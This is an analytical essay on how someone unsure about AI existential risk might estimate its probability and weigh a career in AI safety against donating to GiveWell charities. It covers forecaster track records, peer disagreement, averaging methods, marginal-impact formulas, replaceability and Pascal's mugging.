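Other groups were over- or under-represented, but the effects seem small and don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of the risk. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspects that busy senior people answer less often than junior ones, and these checks can't rule that out.

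The London survey is weaker in this respect. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and they analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited. They didn't pay respondents, and they acknowledge that some probably selected themselves.

### How good are these forecasters?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts, and both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Language models also did much better than expected on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading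 comprehension. Across these four results, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology. For example, superforecasters thought machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts thought 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

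The institute had hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. But forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of extinction or other long-term risks.

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. We can check a forecaster's 70% predictions by seeing whether about 70% of them come true. To check predictions of 0.38% this way, we would need hundreds of similar cases, and humanity can go extinct only once. Our survival so far doesn't help settle the matter, and survival through 2030 wouldn't either, because both groups thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction by then. The median AI expert in the tournament put the probability at 0.02%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.0001%.

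Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group whose median forecasts on tests of AI research ability were mostly right. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction, though many of them were junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their record is decent evidence that worried people can predict what AI will soon be able to do, but not that they are right about the danger.

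The failure to foresee AI's progress matters to anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on AI improving slowly. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the fast one. Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The 0.38% is therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters would say about extinction now, though we can't tell from their new timelines how far they would raise it.

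The next batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters of 2022 will have been badly wrong about timing, but they could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

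## How should a doubter arrive at a probability?

A doubter faced with estimates from under 1% to over 25% can work through the argument alone or rely on people who know more. Most people do some of both. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda distinguishes between what he would believe from his own reasoning and what he believes after taking other people's views into account. He wants the first for motivation and good research, but mostly uses the second for big decisions because he thinks it is more likely to be true.

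### When equally good judges disagree

Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagree, each has been right about half the time. Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that each friend should now think the two answers about equally likely. He similarly argues that if two equally good weather forecasters study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

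Adam Elga, another philosopher, defends this view with an example about horse races. You and an equally good judge watch a long series of races, and neither of you learns the results. If you were 70% sure you were right each time you disagreed, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because your only evidence for it would be that the other judge kept disagreeing with you.

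Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, takes the opposite side, arguing that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, an equal's disagreement alone needn't change your mind. His later paper, *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010), takes a position between the two, in which other people's opinions count as evidence, but so does the evidence they started from. He points out that if two people hold the same belief far too confidently, meeting each other doesn't make it reasonable. Two safety researchers who both say 30% may have made the same mistake.

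Anyone who always moves halfway toward the view of an equal who disagrees also faces a problem. Weatherson (2013) notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some equally good philosophers reject that rule, so its followers must become less sure of it.

Most doubters don't need to settle this dispute. Kelly originally allowed people to stand firm if they had scrutinised the evidence thoroughly, and someone who has read two articles and felt unmoved hasn't done that. The halfway rule applies to equals, and someone who has studied the question for years probably deserves more than half the weight. So both sides give a casual reader reason to move towards the specialists, though the specialists disagree widely among themselves.

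Elga adds that we seldom regard opponents as equals in messy disputes, because we think they are wrong about so many related questions. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly and distrusts comparisons with evolution will give Yudkowsky's estimate little weight, and he will give theirs little weight too. That may be reasonable for people who have thought hard about the related questions, but it gives everyone else too easy an excuse to listen only to people who agree with them.

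### Whose opinion deserves weight?

People who fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying whether it will, so their agreement with each other proves little. Nearly all ghost hunters believe in ghosts for the same reason, and this is no evidence for ghosts. But the people who fear AI could still be right. Plenty of people must have gone into climate science because they were worried about the climate, and they were right to worry. A doubter should ignore how many of these researchers are worried and look at their arguments, along with any predictions that have come true.

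Selection also affects the skeptics. People who find the argument silly rarely spend a year examining it, so many who dismiss it understand only part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's detailed criticism deserves more weight than casual dismissals from a hundred engineers.

Nanda suggests asking whether the experts would find out if they were wrong. He defers more readily to mathematicians than to moral philosophers, because a mathematician can discover that a proof fails. By this test, AI researchers deserve a lot of trust about what current models can do and much less about what a superintelligence would do. Superforecasters have the same problem, since their good record comes from questions that resolved within a few years.

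The number of independent opinions may also be smaller than it looks. Nanda imagines that he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has doubts about Alice, but he sees that two people now believe in the problem, so he joins them. Charlie then sees three believers and joins too, though everyone is still relying on Alice. Published counts of opinion can also mislead. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 specialists, warns that when it reports how many held a view, the rest didn't necessarily disagree, because the subject may never have come up.

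Employees of AI companies are harder to judge. They know things outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave, but many of them own shares that depend on the industry's success. It isn't obvious which way this biases them, because talk of extinction invites regulation but also advertises how powerful the product is. People are more believable when they give something up to speak. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, which is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. Optimists have interests too. Huang sells the chips, and an academic who is famous for doubting the danger would find it embarrassing to change sides.

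The best remedy is to consult people who came to the subject for different reasons. On *Chris_Leong’s Shortform*, a forum thread, an employee of Epoch AI said it would be "pretty bad" for the safety community to rely only on forecasts by its own advocates. Leong replied that he hadn't proposed this, but agreed that organisations need staff with different views to counter bias.

### How the averaging rule changes the answer

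Suppose a doubter has picked three advisers, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. The obvious way to combine them is to take the average:

(0.1% + 1% + 25%) ÷ 3 = 8.7%.

Many forecasters would use the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds against catastrophe are 999 to 1, 99 to 1 and 3 to 1. Multiply the three numbers and take the cube root:

∛(999 × 99 × 3) ≈ 66.7.

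Odds of 66.7 to 1 against equal a probability of 1 in 67.7, or about 1.5%. The second answer is a sixth of the first, even though the doubter learned nothing new about AI between the two calculations.

The rules give different answers because the plain average depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the most optimistic adviser said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the average would still be 8.7%, but the geometric mean would fall about a hundredfold, to 0.015%. Some people do give numbers that small. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* puts the chance that AI safety work is effective below 10⁻⁵⁰. If one adviser gave catastrophe a probability that low, the geometric mean would be practically zero, whatever the other two thought.

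*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average. If one of three advisers has the right answer and you have no idea which, each has a one-in-three chance of being right, which leads to the plain average. The post also argues that decisions depend on probabilities rather than odds. If the danger is important enough to care about, the possibility that the pessimist has good reasons should matter more to you than exactly how small the optimist's number is. The geometric rule can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%.

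One commenter replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people say your ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1%, which would lead you to buy a lot of tickets when you shouldn't. Another commenter said that averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, had far outperformed the plain average on the forecasts he cared about. This is useful evidence about ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody can check which rule works better for human extinction.

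For a career decision, the plain average seems the better starting point, because expected value rises in proportion to the probability. But the lottery example shows that the advisers don't automatically deserve equal weight. Suppose the doubter thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist is the one who is right, and divides the rest equally between the other two:

0.10 × 25% + 0.45 × 1% + 0.45 × 0.1% ≈ 3.0%.

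Most of that 3% still comes from the pessimist, so the doubter would do better to study the pessimist's reasons than the mathematics of averages.

### Two people who tried to make up their minds

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a Finnish data scientist, wrote in 2022 about failing to form a view on AI risk. She had a master's degree in machine learning and five years' experience, and she helped run a group of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can. Many of them took the risk very seriously, but her professors and colleagues didn't. For years she avoided the question by saying that she didn't know enough, that she wasn't talented enough to help anyway, or that other dangers mattered more. Sceptics can copy each other too, and during that time a friend told her that he had become less worried about AI because she knew about it and didn't seem worried.

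Then she decided to read until she understood. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about copying the values of AIs built by aliens in other universes. She found Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much more credible. In a course on AI safety, she noticed that she was playing a character who used the right slang and sounded convinced, and that discussions changed the character's opinions but not her own.

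She had reasons to fear either answer. If the risk was real, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she decided to stop thinking about the subject and treat it as unimportant, and they said yes. By the end she could explain why several easy dismissals of the risk fail, but she still hadn't settled how much the risk mattered.

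Nanda had a similar problem as a student. People told him to work out for himself whether AI risk was real and which research would help, and he thought he had to finish before he graduated. The pressure nearly drove him out of the field. Instead, he took a year to do three internships in AI safety, knowing that he could still go into finance if he disliked them. He asked researchers exactly how their work reduced the risk, and repeated their answers in his own words until they agreed that he had understood. Then he joined Anthropic, still unsure that it was the best option, and his views became clearer as he worked.

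He thinks the question of whether AGI is an existential risk is harder than most PhD topics, so nobody should expect to answer it in a few weeks of reading. He later changed his mind even about his own specialty, working out what happens inside AI models. By 2025 he was running a team at Google DeepMind, and Wiblin reports that he had gone from seeing a small chance that such research would be an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

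Two accounts aren't enough to show which method works best, and Nanda wrote his while working for a company that wants people to join the field. Hyvärinen's technical experience is also out of date, since in 2022 she knew AI from work as a neat tool with narrow uses, which would be a strange description now. But her account is a good warning that reading more won't help much if the obstacle is what your friends will think. Nanda's suggests that a person can act sensibly while still confused, provided the first step is easy to undo.

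Someone with only a weekend could start with the questions that divide informed people. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with Yampolskiy's and found that their disagreements included how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Nanda recommends setting a timer for an hour, writing out the whole case for working on AI safety, and then attacking every part that seems doubtful.

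### Can a person refuse to give a number?

Some doubters will think this arithmetic is bogus, because nobody has a sound basis for any of the inputs. A common reply is that these doubters have an estimate whether they admit it or not, since carrying on as before only makes sense if the risk is low.

Bets are the usual way to uncover a hidden estimate. As *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains, someone who would bet on an event at 99 to 1 and against it at 9 to 1 apparently thinks its probability is between 1% and 10%. The same person might refuse every bet at odds in between because, as the post sensibly points out, whoever is offering the bet may know something they don't. Bets on human extinction are even less revealing, since anyone who bet on extinction and won couldn't collect.

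Careers don't reveal much about people's probabilities either. A teacher who hears about AI risk and keeps teaching may think the risk is tiny. She may also think the risk is large but that she couldn't reduce it, or she may love teaching and feel no duty to give it up.

But if she refuses to estimate the probability, she still has to decide whether to change jobs. Suppose she would change jobs if she learned that the chance of catastrophe was 50% and that she could help. Then the probability matters to her, and by staying she is betting that it is lower or that she can't do much about it. If no probability would change her decision, she doesn't need an estimate.

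A doubter can also give a range instead of a precise number, which Christensen notes may be the reasonable attitude when evidence is thin. Refusing to choose between 2% and 6% is sensible, but it is much harder to justify having no opinion between one in a trillion and 90%, because the lower figure requires near-certainty that the argument fails and the higher one requires great confidence that it succeeds.

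A range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a job would remove a fixed share of the risk, so that it does more good if the risk is higher. A person should then take the job if the probability is above some threshold, which depends on how much their work could achieve and what they would give up. Say their plausible range runs from 1.5% to 8.7%, the two answers that came from the same three advisers. If their threshold is 0.5%, they should take the job, whichever average they use. If it is 20%, they should turn it down. They need a better estimate only if the threshold falls inside the range, at 5% for example. The threshold for refusing a job that adds to the danger may be quite different, so the same range could settle one choice and leave the other open.

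## How much could one career change the outcome?

To set a sensible threshold, a person needs some idea of *q*, how much their own work would lower the chance of catastrophe. Hardly anyone can guess *q* directly. Most people would have no idea whether one more researcher would lower the risk by one in a million or one in a billion.

Splitting *q* into parts makes it a little easier to estimate. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an online calculator where users enter three guesses: the total existential risk from AI, the share of that risk that doubling the safety field would remove, and the size of the field when dangerous systems arrive. Its makers expected the result to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. One reader replied that they were more confused than before.

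### From the total risk to one person's share

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, as before. Let *r* be the share of that risk that disappears when the safety field doubles in size, and let *N* be the number of people already in the field. One more person takes the field from *N* to *N* + 1, which is log₂(1 + 1/*N*) doublings. That person therefore lowers the risk by roughly

*q* = *p* × *r* × log₂(1 + 1/*N*).

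The formula counts doublings because each additional person usually helps less than the one before. Early researchers take the most promising problems, and later ones take what is left or repeat each other's work. On this assumption, growing the field from 2,000 people to 4,000 removes the same share of the risk as growing it from 1,000 to 2,000, even though it takes twice as many recruits.

Suppose a doubter puts the risk at 1%, guesses that doubling the field would remove 5% of it, and thinks that 3,000 people already do this work. Doubling the field would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.95%. One more person adds about 0.00048 doublings, so

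*q* ≈ 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.00048 = 0.00000024,

or about one in four million. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If the catastrophe would kill all of them, one career saves

8.3 billion × 0.00000024 ≈ 2,000 lives

in expectation. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and agrees about everything else gets 200.

The figure of 2,000 lives saved is an average across possible outcomes. Someone who takes the job will almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and people disagree about whether such a small chance of preventing it should be given full weight. The formula also leaves out future generations and the possibility that safety work backfires.

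It also treats every catastrophe as fatal. If a doubter's 1% comes mostly from futures in which people survive but lose control, the doubter should either use their lower figure for extinction or decide how bad losing control would be compared with dying.

### What the same person could do instead

Two thousand lives is less exceptional than it sounds, because people in some ordinary careers can save hundreds by donating. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* recommends four programmes, which provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and cash for parents who get their babies vaccinated. GiveWell estimates that its grants to them between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for every $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 per life, someone who gives away $25,000 a year for 40 years donates $1 million and saves about 200 lives.

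On these guesses, the break-even risk is about 0.1%. Above that, the safety career saves more lives in expectation than the donations. But the answer depends just as much on *r*. If doubling the field would remove only 0.5% of the risk instead of 5%, the break-even risk rises to about 1%. The table shows the expected lives saved by one career for several guesses, always with 3,000 people in the field, for comparison with the donor's 200.

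| Share of the risk removed by doubling the field | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The comparison changes if we count years of life instead of lives. Malaria mostly kills young children, and Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumes that a child saved at age two would live another 58 years. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, according to *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, and would lose about 20 of them in a catastrophe 20 years from now. Saving 200 children from malaria would therefore save 11,600 years of life, while saving 200 people from the catastrophe would save 4,000. This raises the break-even risk from 0.1% to about 0.3%. A catastrophe in the 2090s would take even fewer years from people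 alive today, because most of them would already be dead.

The break-even risk also depends on what a person would realistically do otherwise. Few people give away $1 million. If someone's alternative is a pleasant job and no donations, a risk well below 0.1% might be enough for the safety career to do more good. The threshold is higher for someone who could earn a great deal and give most of it away. Donating $100,000 a year for 40 years saves about 800 lives, which raises the break-even risk to 0.4%.

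### The number nobody has measured

Hazem, a first-year university student deciding between safety research and earning money to donate, searched for evidence on how much safety research reduces the risk and found that nobody had measured it. The only guidance was a comment on an internet forum suggesting that each doubling of effort might remove 5 to 10% of the risk. Hazem took the 5% from the bottom of that range and wrote that the whole field might lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points or by 3, depending almost entirely on this guess.

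There is some evidence that *r* is above zero, at least for present systems. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' training made older Claude models behave better on a test very different from the training. But to estimate *r* from this, we'd need to know whether the improvement will last in much stronger systems, whether companies will use the method, and whether their own engineers would have found it anyway. Surveys don't help much. 80,000 Hours reports that 70% of the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey thought AI safety research should be a higher priority, but a majority also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Both answers could be right whether *r* is 5% or 0.05%.

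People's views about the danger also affect their guesses for *r*. The commenter who told Hubinger that alignment already had enough researchers would give a small *r*. Yudkowsky and Soares would also give a small *r* for most technical research, even though their *p* is very high, but a much larger one for work on an international ban. Since *r* depends on the kind of work, a person should estimate it for the work they would actually do.

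*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that effective altruists should reconsider going straight into AI safety work because they don't know how effective it is. The paper doesn't argue that the work is bad. This uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust a figure like 2,000 lives, but it isn't by itself a reason to avoid the work, since the true figure could as easily be higher as lower.

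A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the expected ethical value of a career in AI safety gave a more confident view. Its author, who was choosing between safety research and an ordinary academic career, made a table of estimates for people with very different opinions. They concluded that a person could reject the case for safety research only by confidently holding an unusual set of beliefs: that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work is very unlikely to be useful, and that humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway.

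As one commenter pointed out, that conclusion depends heavily on counting the vast number of people who might live in the future. It fails if only people now alive count. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.5% and thinks that doubling the field would remove 0.5% of that risk. Neither guess requires much confidence, yet together they imply saving only 100 lives, half as many as the donor saves. Because the factors multiply, two moderate doubts can lower the estimate as much as one extreme doubt.

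*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows that guesses that sound reasonable can give very different results. In its pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only people now alive, each researcher saves about one life per year of work, or 20 in two decades. A donor could save as many with $100,000. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering the probability by five percentage points in five years. Each saves a life for every five minutes of work, but this case also counts some future people.

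### Why the next person matters less than the average person

Both of those forum posts originally made the mistake of estimating what the whole field would achieve and dividing it by the number of people in it. A commenter on the 2022 post objected that this gives the average contribution per person, but someone choosing a career needs to know how much one more person would add. If 1,000 people have a certain chance of preventing disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance. The author accepted the point and added a correction.

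If every doubling of the field is equally useful, dividing its total achievement by its size gives a newcomer about eight times too much credit. Growing from one person to 3,000 takes about eleven and a half doublings, an average of 0.0039 doublings per person, but the next person adds only 0.00048.

Another commenter found this objection nitpicky, because nobody knows how the value of research changes as a field grows. A few extra people might give an organisation the skills it was missing, and then each would add more than the one before. That can happen in a small team, but it's less likely on average across thousands of people, so the correction still seems a reasonable starting point.

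The field has also grown quickly. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 count reached 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. It covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it missed people in universities and ordinary companies. 80,000 Hours now thinks a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, though many focus on dangers other than power-seeking systems.

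If *p* is 1% and *r* is 5%, one more person saved about 20,000 lives in expectation when the field had 300 people, about 5,400 when it had 1,100, and 2,000 with 3,000. An argument that was persuasive in 2022 could therefore be ten times weaker now, even for someone who accepts all its other numbers. According to Hazem, the technical part of the field has been growing by about 21% a year, a rate that doubles it in less than four years. A student who still needs several years of training should use a larger *N* than the current one.

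Estimates of the field's size depend on who counts as a member. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. With 400 people, the formula gives about 15,000 lives. But using a smaller count doesn't make anyone's work more valuable. It should also lower the estimate of what doubling the field would achieve, because 400 extra people would presumably remove less of the risk than 3,000 would.

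### Would someone else have done the job?

The formula assumes that the field gains one person when someone joins it. In practice, a newcomer might take a job that another applicant would have done almost as well. Philosophers call this replaceability. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a doctor who saves ten lives a week at a charity in a poor country. If she had turned down the job, the charity would have hired someone who would have saved nine, so she saves only one extra life a week by taking it.

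If a safety researcher is as replaceable as Sophie, the estimate falls from 2,000 lives to 200, and the break-even risk rises from 0.1% to 1%. The estimate of 200 lives for the donor hardly falls because, as MacAskill notes, whoever would otherwise have done the donor's well-paid job would probably have given away very little.

This way of counting is incomplete because hiring one person sets off a chain of replacements, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* Suppose Maya gets a job at a safety organisation and Tom comes second. Tom may then take a job at another safety organisation, displacing someone else, who looks for a third job, and so on. If there is money for only a fixed number of jobs, somebody at the end of the chain leaves the field and perhaps does something useful elsewhere. If organisations hire everyone who is good enough, nobody has to leave,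 and the field gains a person.

How replaceable a newcomer is depends mainly on whether the field is short of jobs or short of people, and the evidence on this is unclear. Hazem cites figures from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, whose applications were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold, and takes this as a sign that newcomers aren't fully replaceable. But the gap could mean either that few applicants are good enough or that plenty of good ones are competing for too few places, in which case a newcomer would be very easy to replace.

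Applicants can learn more about how replaceable they are by asking the employer than from any general estimate. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) recommends asking what the employer would do if it couldn't hire them. Hiring an applicant probably makes more difference if the post would otherwise stay empty for a year than if the employer has three other good candidates. 80,000 Hours also argues that people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone who uses replaceability to show that a job does little good needs a much more detailed analysis.

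How good a person is at the work may matter even more. A 1989 study of Norwegian academics, which Hazem cites, found that the most productive half wrote almost 85% of the publications. If safety research is similar, someone in the less productive half contributes on average 30% as much as the average researcher. The 2022 forum post argued that newcomers who don't know where they'll end up should expect to make the average contribution, because they might be among the few who achieve the most. One commenter replied that people can often make a decent guess beforehand. Someone who has already published research and can get into a leading PhD programme has better prospects than someone with neither advantage.

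### A beginner with only a few years

Short timelines also limit what one career can do, because a person has to start work before the danger arrives. Hazem imagines a student who graduates in 2029 and works for about 3.6 years before AGI. After that, Hazem assumes, AI will either have made a safety career unnecessary or have gone disastrously wrong. Since beginners produce less than experienced researchers, those 3.6 years amount to about 1.7 years of average work. The whole field will have done roughly 15,000 such years in total, so the student adds about 0.00016 doublings, a third of the figure used above.

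With *p* at 1% and *r* at 5%, this person saves about 680 lives instead of 2,000. Hazem guesses that 30% of a newcomer's contribution wouldn't have happened without them, which leaves about 200 lives, as many as the $1 million donor saves. But the student has given up only 3.6 years of donations rather than 40. At $25,000 a year, those donations total $90,000 and would save 18 lives, so the break-even risk is still slightly under 0.1%.

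Hazem's own total was far higher, equal to $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, or about $5 million a year. It counted about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only people alive today, with nothing else changed, reduces the total to about $1.3 million. Hazem had also attributed a 0.75% chance of catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters whose actual estimate in 2022 was 25%. After a member pointed this out, Hazem warned that other figures were probably wrong too and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. It is still useful for that, because a sceptic who never believed the forecasters has no reason to adopt the corrected figure, which would make safety work look better.

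### Is the danger worth public money?

One career is a tiny part of the effort, and some economists and philosophers have asked how much a whole country should spend. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution, which is based on how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses a range of figures, of which $7 million is the lowest.

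Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. They count this benefit only at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even without counting future generations.

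They made most of these assumptions deliberately cautious. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and with a more typical value of life and discount rate, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost. But they support the assumed 0.1-point reduction only by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the package would fail the cost-benefit test under the cautious assumptions. The package is also mostly about pandemics, with work on AI accounting for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise.

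*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of national income each year to reduce the risk is worthwhile, even ignoring any benefit to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the country gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His result also depends on how well the spending works, so the uncertainty about *r* affects it too.

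These are good arguments for public spending, but a career has to meet a higher standard. An American agency may approve a measure that costs several million dollars per life saved, while a donor can save a life abroad for $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of at most $80,000 each, or $16,000 each on their best guess. The AI part might be much more cost-effective than the rest. Its $10 billion would save lives at $40,000 each if it lowered the risk by 0.005 percentage points, and at $2,000 each if it lowered the risk by 0.1 points.

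## Is it reasonable to stake a career on a small chance?

Under the guesses used earlier, a doubter who puts the risk at 1% would save 2,000 lives in expectation by working on AI safety, but would have only about a one-in-four-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who donates $1 million can be fairly sure of saving about 200 people. Some people think it's a mistake to choose a remote chance of an enormous benefit over a nearly certain benefit, even if the remote chance has the higher expected value. They often compare safety work to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment.

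### The mugger's offer

Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky replaced the infinity with a very large finite number in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

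You would give the threat a tiny probability. But an enormous number takes only a few symbols to write, so the mugger can always name one big enough to outweigh your doubt, and paying then has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky said he would question his own grasp of rationality before he paid, but he couldn't say which step in the reasoning was wrong.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he can use magic to give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal hands it over because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and lose only one.

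Critics say that people who give their careers to AI safety are making Pascal's mistake of letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide what they do. Defenders usually reply that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny, since many specialists put it at 10% or more.

### The chance that you make the difference

Elliott Thornley, who worked with Shulman on the case for government spending, argued in April 2026 that this reply misses the point. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make it land on heaven in return for your wallet. You don't believe him, but he insists that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%. That shouldn't persuade you, because the 50% is only *p*, and your decision depends on *q*, the chance that handing over the wallet would prevent the disaster.

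Thornley still thinks safety work passes this test, because the outcome is wide open and you are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and chief executives who will shape it. Such a short chain of acquaintances is weak evidence of influence, because a plumber in Ohio is also about four acquaintances away from the president and has almost no influence on nuclear policy. The estimate based on the size of the field is a better guide, and it supports Thornley's conclusion, since even one in four million is 2.5 billion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

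The mugger can also raise his offer as high as he likes, whereas safety work can save at most 8.3 billion lives if we count only people now alive. If a person's chance of preventing the catastrophe is below about one in 40 million, the safety career can be expected to save fewer people than the donor's 200, so expected value favours donating without any special rule against muggers. But for someone who also counts 10 quadrillion future people, donating comes out ahead only if that chance is below one in 50 trillion.

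Even Yudkowsky has said that people worried about existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny chances of huge benefits. If the probability can be as small as you like, the argument reaches the same conclusion whatever the facts are.

### Guarding against one-in-a-million failures

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* that people routinely take precautions against chances about this small. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot will probably never need the practice, but nobody thinks it's unreasonable to do it. Astronomers also watch for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation, although Lewis puts the chance of an impact at between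 one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold above which a chance shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging. The doubter's chance of one in four million falls just short. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but otherwise shares the doubter's guesses gets about one in 400,000, which is above the threshold.

The analogy is weaker when we compare how much people give up. Pilots spend a few days in a simulator and most of their working time flying passengers. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seat belts and helmets. Wearing them is sensible, but that doesn't make every sacrifice sensible for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. The astronomers are a closer match, since some of them spend whole careers on asteroids.

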